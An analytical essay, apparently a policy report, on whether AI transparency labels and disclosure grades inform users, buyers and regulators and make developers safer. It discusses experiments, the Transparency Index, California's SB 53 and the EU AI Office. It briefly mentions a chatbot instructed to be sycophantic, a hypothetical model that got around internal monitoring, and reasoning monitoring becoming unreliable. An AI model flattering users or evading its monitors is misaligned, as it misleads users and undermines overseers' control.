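In the experiment itself, participants kept relying on the labels. In one group, a third of the posts people saw had the wrong label or were missing one. People in that group still tended to treat a label as a sign that a claim was false, and the errors had no detectable effect on their overall ability to tell true claims from false ones.

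They may have had trouble spotting the errors. In the group with the wrong labels, 72 percent thought they had seen AI images without a label, but so did 67 percent of the group whose labels were all correct.

Errors in a transparency label would be even harder for users to spot, because they can look at a picture but can't see Brightwater's test logs. If Brightwater got a high tier because of its false figure, customers would probably rely on the tier until someone publicly corrected it. They might then trust every company's label less, including the accurate ones. The label's operator should therefore announce corrections as prominently as the original grades, and shouldn't count on users to find mistakes.

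### Warnings that changed opinions more than decisions

Users may understand a message and still act as they would have without it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, using sycophantic AI, which flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. They registered their predictions and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose favorable results afterward.

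The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but with one of four banners at the top of the screen:

- no banner
- a statement that the chatbot is AI and not human
- a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
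- the same warning, plus a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the typical spread in people's answers. Participants who saw these warnings also thought the chatbot was less objective and said they were less likely to use it again.

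But they were about as sure as everyone else that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologize or make things better. The warnings reduced their trust in the adviser but did not clearly reduce the effect of the advice.

The results don't rule out a small benefit from the warnings, although the paper's title says that they did not shift the AI's influence. Before the study, Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. For the two stronger warnings, the plausible range for the fall in people's belief that they were right extends to 0.19 and 0.20. A larger study might therefore find a modest effect, but probably not a large one.

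The experiment tested a warning rather than a grade, and participants couldn't switch to another chatbot, which is the main thing a transparency tier is meant to help people do. Their lower willingness to return is the result closest to a choice. The experiment is also more relevant to people who already use Halden's model than to people choosing a model. A banner about Halden's weak safeguards might make an existing user think less of the company without making the conversation any safer.

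### When a letter grade changed the choice

The clearest evidence that a grade can change which model people choose comes from an experiment on energy use. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 British workers to choose between two fictional language models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Some participants saw only the stars. Others also saw an energy grade from A to G, which was F for the five-star model and B for the three-star model.

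Adding the energy grade raised the share of people who chose the three-star model from 4.7 percent to 39.3 percent. That is a very large effect for a single letter, especially since people had to accept a lower performance rating to get the better grade. The effect was stronger among people with more positive attitudes toward protecting the environment.

A transparency tier would probably have a smaller effect. Klesel and Messer chose British participants because they already knew the European energy label, whereas a new tier would need explaining. The screen also showed very little besides the stars and the letter, and the only downside of the choice was spending a few minutes with a weaker-looking model. A real customer would also consider price, features and what colleagues use. Klesel and Messer expect a weaker effect outside the laboratory.

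The experiment couldn't show whether anyone was better off, because both options were secretly the same model, GPT-4o mini. People who picked the "efficient" option saved no energy, and they reported lower satisfaction and quality than those who picked the other.

Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. It may be one, since the stars had led people to expect a weaker model. But people chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how critical they were of AI in general. If the effect is real, customers of Corrie, the hypothetical company with strong safeguards and a one-page report, might think less of its product because of its low tier, even if they noticed nothing wrong with it.

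### Gadgets, groceries and restaurants

Labels for other products have a longer history. For internet-connected devices, such as cameras and thermostats, researchers have proposed security and privacy labels modeled on the nutrition panels on food. *Ask the Experts* (2020) describes the design of one such label, which drew on three rounds of consultation with 22 experts about what it should contain and on interviews with 15 consumers. This work aimed to make the label easier to see and read, and did not test what people would buy.

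*Caveat (IoT) Emptor* (2023) describes two later surveys that came closer to measuring buying behavior. One asked 1,371 people how different items on a label affected their sense of risk and their willingness to buy a device. The other found that its 180 participants were willing to pay a substantial premium for better security and privacy. But people may say they would pay more in a survey, where security is the obvious subject, than they would spend in a shop.

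People also care more about security for some devices than for others. *Security Update Labels* (2019) describes a survey of 200 people in which security and privacy mattered to buyers of home cameras and smart thermostats but not to buyers of smart toothbrushes. AI users may make similar distinctions. Someone who plans to discuss a medical diagnosis has more reason to look up a developer's tier than someone who wants recipe ideas.

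In a large French trial that Dubois and co-authors published in 2021, researchers put four different labels on food in supermarkets. The Nutri-Score, a colored letter from A to E on the front of packages, did best, but the labels' effects on purchases were far smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. A 2024 review by Peters and Verhagen also raised the problem of publication bias, in which favorable results are more likely to be published. If the effect of an AI grade shrank as much outside the laboratory, the jump that Klesel and Messer found could become a change of a few percentage points.

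Restaurant hygiene grades once seemed to work all the way to the fifth step. Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurants in 1998, and in 2003 Jin and Leslie reported that the grades had improved hygiene and reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness. In 2019, Ho and co-authors re-examined the finding on illness with more data and disputed it. Southern California had a major salmonella outbreak before the grades began, so admissions would have fallen as it ended, even without them. Admissions fell similarly in neighboring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

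A restaurant hygiene grade describes the kitchen itself, so a diner who reads an A as "clean" is roughly right. If it is still hard to show that such grades make people healthier, it will be harder to show a benefit from an AI transparency grade, which covers only what a company has published.

An evaluation that compares the years before and after a transparency label's launch could have the same problem as Jin and Leslie's. If a label started in January 2027, when New York's disclosure law takes effect, and users then made better-informed choices, the cause could be the label, the law or the publicity around both. Randomly assigning which users see the label would separate its effect from the others.

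### Popular models and their documentation

Another way to look for an effect is to check whether better-documented models already attract more users. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the depth of documentation for the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face by counting words related to safety and governance. Download counts explained less than 1 percent of the variation in depth.

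The developer mattered more than the download count. Documentation for models from Meta and Google tended to contain more of these words, and documentation for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, contained fewer. Among these 500 models, at least, a user could learn almost nothing about the depth of a model's documentation from its download count. This is a problem for people who treat popularity as a sign of protection, as some of Cao and colleagues' interviewees did.

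The study doesn't show whether users would ignore a label, because nobody in it saw one. It also doesn't show that users don't care about documentation. Comparing the documentation of 500 models would take weeks, so users who care but lack the time would behave just like users who don't care. A label is supposed to help the users who lack the time.

The measurements also have limits. With a word count, as with a page count, vague sentences can score higher than a short, precise test result. Download counts may include automated systems that fetch the same model repeatedly. The study also covers only popular models, and a relationship might be visible if it included the thousands that hardly anyone uses.

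Finally, most people who download model files are developers or researchers. The teacher would use a chatbot on a company's website and never visit Hugging Face. Even a strong link between documentation and downloads would therefore have been little evidence about her.

### The missing trial

A randomized trial could test the label itself at modest cost. Researchers would randomly assign participants to three groups and ask them to choose among four chatbots with invented names.

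| Group | What participants see next to each chatbot |
|---|---|
| No label | Price, speed and a performance rating |
| Tier | The same, plus the company's transparency tier |
| Tier with statement | The same, plus "This grade covers how promptly and fully the company reports on safety. It does not show that the product is safe." |

Two of the chatbots would be in Tier 1 and two in Tier 3, and each pair would include one with strong safeguards and one with weak ones. The Tier 1 companies would publish their attack results in a report one click away, while the Tier 3 companies would publish a page of general assurances. The researchers would shuffle the prices and performance ratings among the chatbots from one participant to the next, so that neither could explain a preference for a tier.

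Each participant would get the teacher's task of picking a chatbot that resists attempts to extract dangerous information, and would earn a bonus for picking one that does, so people would choose more carefully than in a survey. The design also separates two ways of using a label. People who pick a Tier 1 chatbot without reading further would be right half the time, the same as picking at random, while people who use the tier to choose which reports to read, and then read them, could be right every time.

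The researchers could measure all five steps:

- **Seeing:** after the chatbots have disappeared from the screen, participants say whether there was a grade and what it was.
- **Reading:** they choose a description of what the grade covers from a list.
- **Concluding:** they say which chatbot is safest according to the comparison page alone, with "the page does not show this" as the correct answer in every group.
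- **Choosing:** the researchers record which reports participants open and which chatbot they pick.
- **Benefiting:** they compare how often each group picks a chatbot with strong safeguards.

The most important comparison is between the two groups that see a tier, because it tests whether adding the statement makes people less likely to wrongly conclude that a Tier 1 chatbot is safer. Suppose half the people who see only a tier make this mistake. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 40 percent when the statement is added, the researchers would need about 385 people in each group. For a fall to 45 percent, they would need about 1,560 in each, or 4,680 across the three groups. With ten-minute sessions paid at $12 an hour, the rate in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, basic pay for this larger trial would be about $9,400. Bonuses and the recruitment website's fees would add to that,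 but the trial would still cost far less than the cheapest audit of one developer.

With more participants, the researchers could also test how people respond to a correction. Halfway through, they could tell a random half of the people in the tier groups that one company had lost its Tier 1 grade over a false figure, then ask everyone to choose again. If people avoided only that company, the correction would have worked. If they stopped using the tiers altogether, one dishonest company could make the label useless to honest ones.

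The trial would have the same weakness as other laboratory studies, because participants know that someone is watching and have little else to do. A second stage could run on a real comparison website, which would show the tier to a random half of its visitors for a few months. These visitors would have their own reasons for choosing a chatbot, and many would probably ignore the tier.

The label's operator should decide in advance how the results would change the design. If the statement corrected the misunderstanding, it should appear wherever the tier does, including in advertisements. If people still took Tier 1 to mean "safe", the operator could replace the tier with a plain description, such as "full safety report, published on release day", and test that the same way. If the description failed too, it would be better to give the grade only to people with the time and training to read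 the reports behind it, rather than to the public.

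## Do regulators and corporate buyers learn anything from ratings?

Regulators and corporate buyers can learn more from a rating than most shoppers can, because they can read the report behind it and ask the company for more information. The best-documented case is in California, where the governor's advisers used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to show how little AI developers disclosed. Their advice helped shape SB 53, but the law's requirements don't follow the index's scores.

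### What an expert can do with a grade

Suppose a bank is choosing between models from the three hypothetical companies, Halden, Brightwater and Corrie. Halden and Brightwater are in Tier 1 and Corrie is in Tier 3. If the bank excluded every supplier below Tier 2, it would reject Corrie, which has the best safeguards, and still consider Brightwater, which published a false figure.

An analyst with a few days to spare could do better by signing a confidentiality agreement with Corrie and asking for its unpublished test results. She could also compare the other two system cards and ask why attackers got past Halden's safeguards 31 times in 50 and Brightwater's only 3 times. Brightwater might have much better safeguards, or it might have left something out, so she would ask for the testers' logs. The bank could then write the published figures into its contract, so that a false figure would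 be a breach.

The analyst would learn little from the tiers. The item-by-item scores would help her more because they would show which results each company had published and which ones she could compare.

Bommasani and colleagues, the governor's advisers, name three ways in which governments benefit from greater transparency. It helps them check the AI they buy, design policy, and decide where to use limited enforcement staff. A rating seems well suited to the last of these, but it could send investigators to the wrong company. Suppose an agency can investigate three of 12 developers each year:

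| How the agency chooses | Brightwater's chance of an investigation in one year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| The three lowest grades | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| The two lowest grades and one of the other ten at random | 10 percent | 27 percent |
| Three at random | 25 percent | 58 percent |

This assumes that the grades stay the same. An agency that relied on them alone would keep investigating Corrie and never reach Brightwater. It would do better to treat a low grade as a reason to request documents, and to choose which companies to investigate partly at random and partly by whether their figures look unusual compared with other companies' figures.

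It is easy to overestimate how much experts use ratings, because they can cite one without acting on it. The difference would look something like this:

| Reader | Citing a rating | Changing a decision because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Quoting an average score in a policy paper | Demanding a test result that the rating showed was missing |
| Public or corporate buyer | Noting the grade in a supplier's file | Rejecting the supplier or adding a contract term |
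| Insurer | Asking for the grade on an application form | Charging a different premium |
| Investor | Mentioning the grade in a research note | Buying, selling or voting differently |

Insurers would find a disclosure grade especially hard to use. To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often companies with a given grade cause losses, and a dozen developers with few claims between them provide too little data to estimate that. Investors can use a grade more loosely, much as some use ratings of environmental and social conduct.

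### From the index to the law

The California advisers called the 2024 edition of the Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers, "a key resource" for finding areas where developers disclosed too little. They recommended more transparency in five areas and quoted average scores from the index for three of them.

| Area | Average score quoted from the index | Does SB 53 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
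| How developers acquire data | 32 percent | No, although a separate 2024 law covers training data |
| Safety practices | 47 percent for risks, 31 percent for mitigations | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
| Security of model weights | None | Yes |
| Testing before release | None | Yes, in summary form |
| Effects once people use the models | 15 percent | Only through reports of serious incidents |

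SB 53 mostly leaves out the area with the lowest score (the last row) and covers two areas for which the advisers quoted no score, so legislators did not follow the scores. This may have been reasonable, because the law is about catastrophic risk and the advisers suggested that companies that host models could report on how the models are used better than the developers could.

The advisers' report clearly influenced the law. In AGORA's copy of the law, the opening findings cite the working group, and an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. The committee quotes the report's passage on safety practices at length but stops just before the sentence with the index's scores, so legislators who read the quotation would have seen the argument for disclosure without them.

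Much of the law also has other origins. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, before the working group existed, and that bill already included safety protocols, cybersecurity and outside audits. In a press release, his office described SB 53 as turning the companies' own voluntary commitments into law. Legislators might well have required the same disclosures without the index.

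Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and Alexander Wan worked on both the index and the California report that used it, so their use of it doesn't show that officials with no connection to an index would seek it out. The index helped these advisers argue that the industry was opaque, but there is no clear sign that it changed any particular requirement.

The law also sets no common format for reporting, although legislators called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in their findings (reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K*, a 2026 dataset of legal rules and cases). The committee warned that differences in the depth of model cards can create a false impression that some models are safer than others. An outside scorer who applies one checklist to every card can supply some of the missing standardization, but only for what companies choose to include.

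### What California can check

About a month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener said it was too soon to judge its effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice. It presents the law as a "trust but verify" system that will produce evidence for later policy.

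Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's early choices will affect for years how the state manages AI risks. These choices include which companies the rules cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials sort incident reports to find the most urgent.

The first two also matter to anyone who rates developers. A scorer can't treat a missing report as a violation without knowing whether the law covers the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that SB 53 doesn't require developers to register, so the state has to identify the covered companies itself. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the requirements as flexible, with companies filling them in as they establish best practices. Until the state or the industry settles on a minimum level of detail, each scorer will have to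 choose one.

The state receives some information that scorers don't, including summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models. An official could check these against the public system cards. If Halden told the state that its model had twice got around internal monitoring, but left this out of its public account of the model's risks, the official could ask why. A rating based on public documents couldn't reveal the omission.

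The public can't see these summaries, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that companies could publish redacted versions. This would take little extra work, since they already have to write the summaries, and it would give scorers something new to assess.

Regulators can receive a claim more easily than they can check it. ARI, an advocacy group that favors stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to reduce opposition, according to the Assembly committee. They also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. If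 Brightwater used contractors to attack its model, they would be the people most likely to know if the figure of 3 in 50 was false, but SB 53 would not protect them for reporting it.

Outside scoring could help the state most by identifying possible false statements. The Attorney General can sue over a false statement but first needs a reason to suspect one. A scorer who finds a contradiction in a system card could publish a note about it in a few hours, and that note would be more useful to an investigator than a tier.

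Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Eight days after their study appeared, Governor Newsom went further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), his recommendations include baseline state standards, independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

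These recommendations would need new legislation. If they became law, the state would have independent test results and would rely less on grades based on public documents. Buyers would still need the grades unless the state published the results.

### Showing the choices without grading them

Even a regulator with full access to a company's tests can misread the results, because the results depend on choices that look technical but involve judgment. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. When testing the model's capabilities, OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task.

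To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a model is given 100 dangerous tasks, completes 20, fails 30 and refuses 50.

| How the company counts refusals | Calculation | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As successes | (20 + 50) ÷ 100 | 70 percent |
| As failures | 20 ÷ 100 | 20 percent |
| Not at all | 20 ÷ 50 | 40 percent |

OpenAI's choice is the cautious one because it is more likely to overstate the danger than to miss it. But if Halden followed the first rule and Brightwater the second, a buyer would think Halden's model was far more dangerous even if the two models behaved identically. A completeness score wouldn't help, since both companies would get full credit for stating their rule.

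Martino Lena's second example is also from the Astra card. OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released the model anyway and relied mainly on the model having learned to behave well. In the third example, Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Martino Lena considers all these decisions potentially defensible, but she objects that companies don't have to present them as decisions that someone could have made differently.

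She proposes that the EU's AI Office maintain an organized public list of the points in a model's life at which a developer has to make such judgments. The list could follow the stages in the EU code, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. For each point, the developer would record what it decided and on what principles. The AI Office could then see which choices most companies made and which companies regularly differed, but it would not prescribe an answer.

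This would suit expert readers better than a letter grade. A regulator who saw that 11 companies counted refusals the same way and a twelfth did not would know what to ask. All three of Martino Lena's examples are based on public documents, so the AI Office could start with a list based on such documents without waiting for companies to cooperate.

One risk is that the list only adds paperwork. If the rule sets no standard for answers, a developer could satisfy it by writing "we considered this proportionate" next to every item. This would be harder if developers also had to give the main alternative to each choice and its effect on the result. In the example above, the company would have to print 70 percent and 20 percent side by side. The list would also miss any choice that regulators hadn't thought of, and companies may have the least reason to mention those.

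Journalists could easily turn the taxonomy into a ranking by counting how often each company made the cautious choice. The AI Office couldn't prevent this, but it could avoid encouraging it by publishing the reasons for each choice. A label based on the same entries could give companies credit for explaining their choices, whatever they chose.

### Should a regulator issue the label?

The strongest argument for having a regulator issue the label is that it can demand evidence. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to require documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Apple and Microsoft could decline to take part in the Transparency Index, but they couldn't refuse a lawful demand for documents as easily. An official grade would also matter more to buyers, and a public agency could keep issuing it after a nonprofit would have run out of grant money.

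But a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee good data. In an analogous case from another field, California requires producers of plastic packaging to report how much single-use plastic they sell, so that the state can set a baseline for a 25 percent cut by 2032. Only about half had reported, and some of the data was wrong, according to the L.A. Times' *Plastic producers face scrutiny after half fail to report data* (2026). The state agency had estimated the baseline at 2.9 million tons, but in November it switched to the producers' figure of 1.03 million, although neither the law nor the regulations required it to. As a result, the planned cut fell from about 37 pounds of plastic per Californian to 13.

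A dozen AI developers would be much easier to track, and a missing report from one of them would be hard to overlook. The choice of baseline is the more relevant warning, because an agency that graded AI developers would have to define a complete report, and the companies would have the most detailed proposal ready.

An official grade could also look like official approval. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". A state seal reading "Tier 1" next to Halden's weakly protected model would carry a similar risk. If someone used the model in an attack, the company could point to its grade, and officials would have to explain that they had graded only its documentation.

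Politics could change the criteria too. Newsom vetoed one safety bill in 2024, signed a much lighter one in 2025 and called for state standards and shutdown powers in 2026. Wiener has predicted that audit requirements could return under California's next governor. Each change may have been justified, but if a label's criteria changed this often, its grades would be hard to compare from year to year. The federal government also opposes many state AI rules, so a state agency might avoid giving a low grade to a company with political allies in Washington.

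An independent issuer can work faster. It can rescore a company the day after a new system card appears and change a bad indicator without a public consultation. It can also publish a low grade for a company that the government wants to attract, and readers are less likely to mistake its opinion for a license. But it has to work with what companies give it. It also faces pressure, because it depends on donors and its experts may hope to work for the companies they grade. Since contributing to the Carnegie study, one participant has moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives developers' reports. These moves aren't evidence of bias in the study, but they show how small the pool of experts is.

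Some states are trying a middle way, in which the government approves private organizations to do the checking. California's two bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, became law on September 9, 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors must register from 2029, and someone who had major responsibility for a system at the company can't audit it within 12 months. Organizations can also seek a higher, voluntary status as state-approved verifiers. Governor Newsom has since ordered agencies to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. Because an audit can help reduce a developer's liability for harm, insurers and corporate buyers may start asking for one.

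Connecticut's pilot runs from 2027 to 2030 and allows the state to approve up to five verifiers. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that companies take part voluntarily and that the verifiers can't compel access to those that don't. A company can use the results in certain private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but they aren't admissible in state enforcement actions. This limit is sensible because it keeps companies from using a private certificate as a defense against the regulator.

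For a disclosure label, dividing the work by type of information would make more sense. The regulator could publish facts that only it can establish, such as which companies the law covers and when each required report arrived. An independent organization could then judge how complete the reports were and assign the tiers. If it judged poorly, a competitor could publish a different grade based on the same facts, which would be much harder if the state had issued the only official grade.

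## Do grades make developers safer or only better documented?

A developer can raise its disclosure grade by improving its documents, whether or not it improves its safeguards. The grade makes its models safer only if someone responds to what the documents reveal and the developer changes more than the documents. Halden, the hypothetical company with the candid system card, reports that several hundred employees can copy its model's weights. A label could lead Halden to restrict that access through the following chain of events.

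| Step | If it works | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a grade | The scorer's report mentions how many employees can copy the weights | Halden leaves the number out, or the scorer misses it |
| Someone rewards or punishes Halden | A bank refuses to sign until Halden limits access | Buyers compare only price and performance |
| Halden responds | Managers put a team on the problem | Managers decide that losing the bank is cheaper |
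| Halden's conduct changes | Only 20 employees can copy the weights | Halden rewrites the passage and leaves access as it was |

Most of the evidence about AI companies covers the third step. It shows that some companies publish more when someone grades them, but not that they build safer models.

### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The closest thing to a test is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has scored some of the same companies three times. Its mean score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025.

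The rise in 2024 came with a change of method. The researchers searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but for the second, 14 developers submitted reports that could include previously unpublished information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and concludes that the index probably contributed to the improvement. An earlier version of the study, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024), attributes 14.2 of the 21 points gained to this new information. Without it, the mean score would have been about 44.

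This is good evidence that a rating can get companies to publish more. But much of what they published had little to do with safety. Wan and colleagues describe the new information as mostly about human labor in creating training data, the computing power used in training, and usage policies. Several companies clarified that they used no human labor for their data, which is useful to know, but they had not changed how they built their models. The companies did set up internal procedures for preparing their reports, which could make later disclosures easier.

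The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Some of the adapted indicators became stricter. Only seven companies wrote their own reports, down from 14. Four companies were scored for the first time, and all four finished in the bottom half.

The mix of companies explains much of the drop. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their average fell from about 55 to 49, or 6 points instead of 17. Seven of the nine scored lower, but large gains by IBM and Writer kept the average up. Six companies appear in all three editions:

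| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

(One passage in the 2025 paper gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but the changes it reports from year to year match the table.)

These scores still reflect changes in the questions as well as in disclosure. Comparing individual answers avoids this problem. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta listed the kinds of behavior it prohibited for Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how staff and software enforced its usage rules, and the card for o3 contained much less about this. So some companies became less open while the index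 was grading them. They might have disclosed even less without it, but there is no group of ungraded companies to compare them with.

### Why settle for the middle?

Wan and colleagues suggest that the Frontier Model Forum's members want to avoid a low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. Differences between companies' customers give this some support. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy for this reason. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* also reports that customer requests led some companies to take part. A high score may therefore be worth more to a company whose buyers ask for details.

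Meta fell from first to last among the six companies in the table, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Both wrote their own reports in 2025, so they weren't simply ignoring the index, but neither appeared to try hard to avoid a low rank. They may worry only about finishing last, or they may have stronger reasons to keep quiet. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and Google argued that publishing its computing figures could help competitors work out its methods.

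Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team, attributes the scores mainly to how much each company values transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. That explanation fits the pattern at least as well. If nobody rewards or punishes companies much, a company that already cares about openness will score well, and one that doesn't can drop 29 points with little consequence.

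The Future of Life Institute's grades have not prevented a retreat on safety promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that, according to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and pointed out that more than half the companies now answer it. That suggests somebody inside the companies is paying attention, but a company can answer a survey without becoming safer.

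### A zero is not proof of bad practice

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and watermarks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of each. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

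The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and zeros for 11 of the 16. A zero means only that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence from the company, which may still have protected its models. Seven of the eight commitments did not include a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some of the companies also did little model development and had few weights to protect.

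Suppose ten of 16 companies have good security and five of them describe it publicly. Those five would get credit and the other 11 would get zero, the same number as in the study. But five of those 11 would also have good security, and nobody could tell which five from the scores.

The next year, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 companies in their index disclosed measures against theft of their model weights, some for the first time because of the index. The two studies covered different companies and used different criteria, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the new disclosures show how a company can gain a point without making its weights any harder to steal.

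A company could also get credit for a practice it had described and then abandoned, because Wang and colleagues used only what companies themselves had published, not leaks or news reports. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show they had been fulfilled, and that companies report their progress, for instance after six months, in a form the public can verify. When there is no public evidence for an item, a label should use "no public evidence" instead of "fail".

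### When a public test changed the product

There is better evidence that ratings can change AI products when they grade the products themselves. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* cites a follow-up to a 2018 study of face-recognition software as a precedent. In the original study, Buolamwini and Gebru tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ identified people's gender in photographs, and named the companies when they published the results. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

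Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later. For darker-skinned women, IBM's error rate had fallen from about 35 to 17 percent, Face++'s from 35 to 4 and Microsoft's from 21 to 1.5. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, and found error rates of 31 and 23 percent, not much better than the named companies' original rates.

The companies were not assigned at random, and some may have tuned their software to the test, since the follow-up used the same photographs. But they could not have lowered their error rates by writing a longer report. A disclosure label, by contrast, would have given them credit for publishing the 35 percent figure and relied on customers or journalists to make them lower it.

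### Company ratings that follow the paperwork

No study has measured whether disclosure grades make frontier AI safer, so the available evidence comes from analogous cases. The closest is ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, often using what the companies report about themselves.

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance disagree widely. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six rating agencies and found an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Credit ratings agree much more closely. The paper traced 56 percent of the divergence in ESG ratings to agencies measuring the same subject in different ways, 38 percent to agencies covering different subjects, and only 6 percent to agencies weighting subjects differently. If ratings of AI developers are similar,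 agreeing on what counts as, say, evidence of outside testing will reduce disagreement more than publishing the weights.

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found that rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. One explanation is that extra information gives raters more to interpret when they have no common standard for interpreting it. Two graders could likewise disagree more about whether a model is safe after reading a fuller system card, even if they agree that the card is complete.

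The most worrying result comes from Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), who studied American investment funds and the companies they held. The companies' ESG scores were related to how much they voluntarily disclosed, but not to their compliance with labor and environmental laws or their carbon emissions.

Other studies suggest that ratings help. Chatterji and Toffel (2010) found that companies with poor environmental ratings later improved their environmental performance more than companies with better ratings or none.

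Disclosure without a grade has also improved safety. In 2010, a law began requiring companies registered with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records, which were already public elsewhere, in their financial reports. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared these companies' mines with those of other owners and found that the rule reduced safety citations by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent. Apparently the records mattered more once they were in a document that executives and investors read. The result may not carry over to AI developers, because they choose most of their own tests, while the mining companies were reporting accidents and violations that inspectors already tracked.

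### Surgeons and the sickest patients

Ratings based on results are harder to satisfy with documents, but people can still improve their results in ways that help nobody. Around 1990, New York State began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, first by hospital and then by surgeon, adjusted for how sick the patients were. Between 1989 and 1992, the adjusted death rate fell 41 percent, from 4.17 to 2.45 percent, according to Hannan et al. (1994).

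Some of that drop may have come from better record-keeping. Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9 to 17.4 percent in two years. Patients with more recorded illnesses have a higher expected death rate, so a hospital that records more illnesses looks better at surgery even if the same number of patients die.

Surgeons could also avoid the sickest patients. Pennsylvania published similar ratings, and when Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed heart surgeons there, 63 percent said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used Medicare records to compare elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in states without such ratings. They found that surgery shifted toward healthier patients, costs rose, and sicker patients had worse outcomes.

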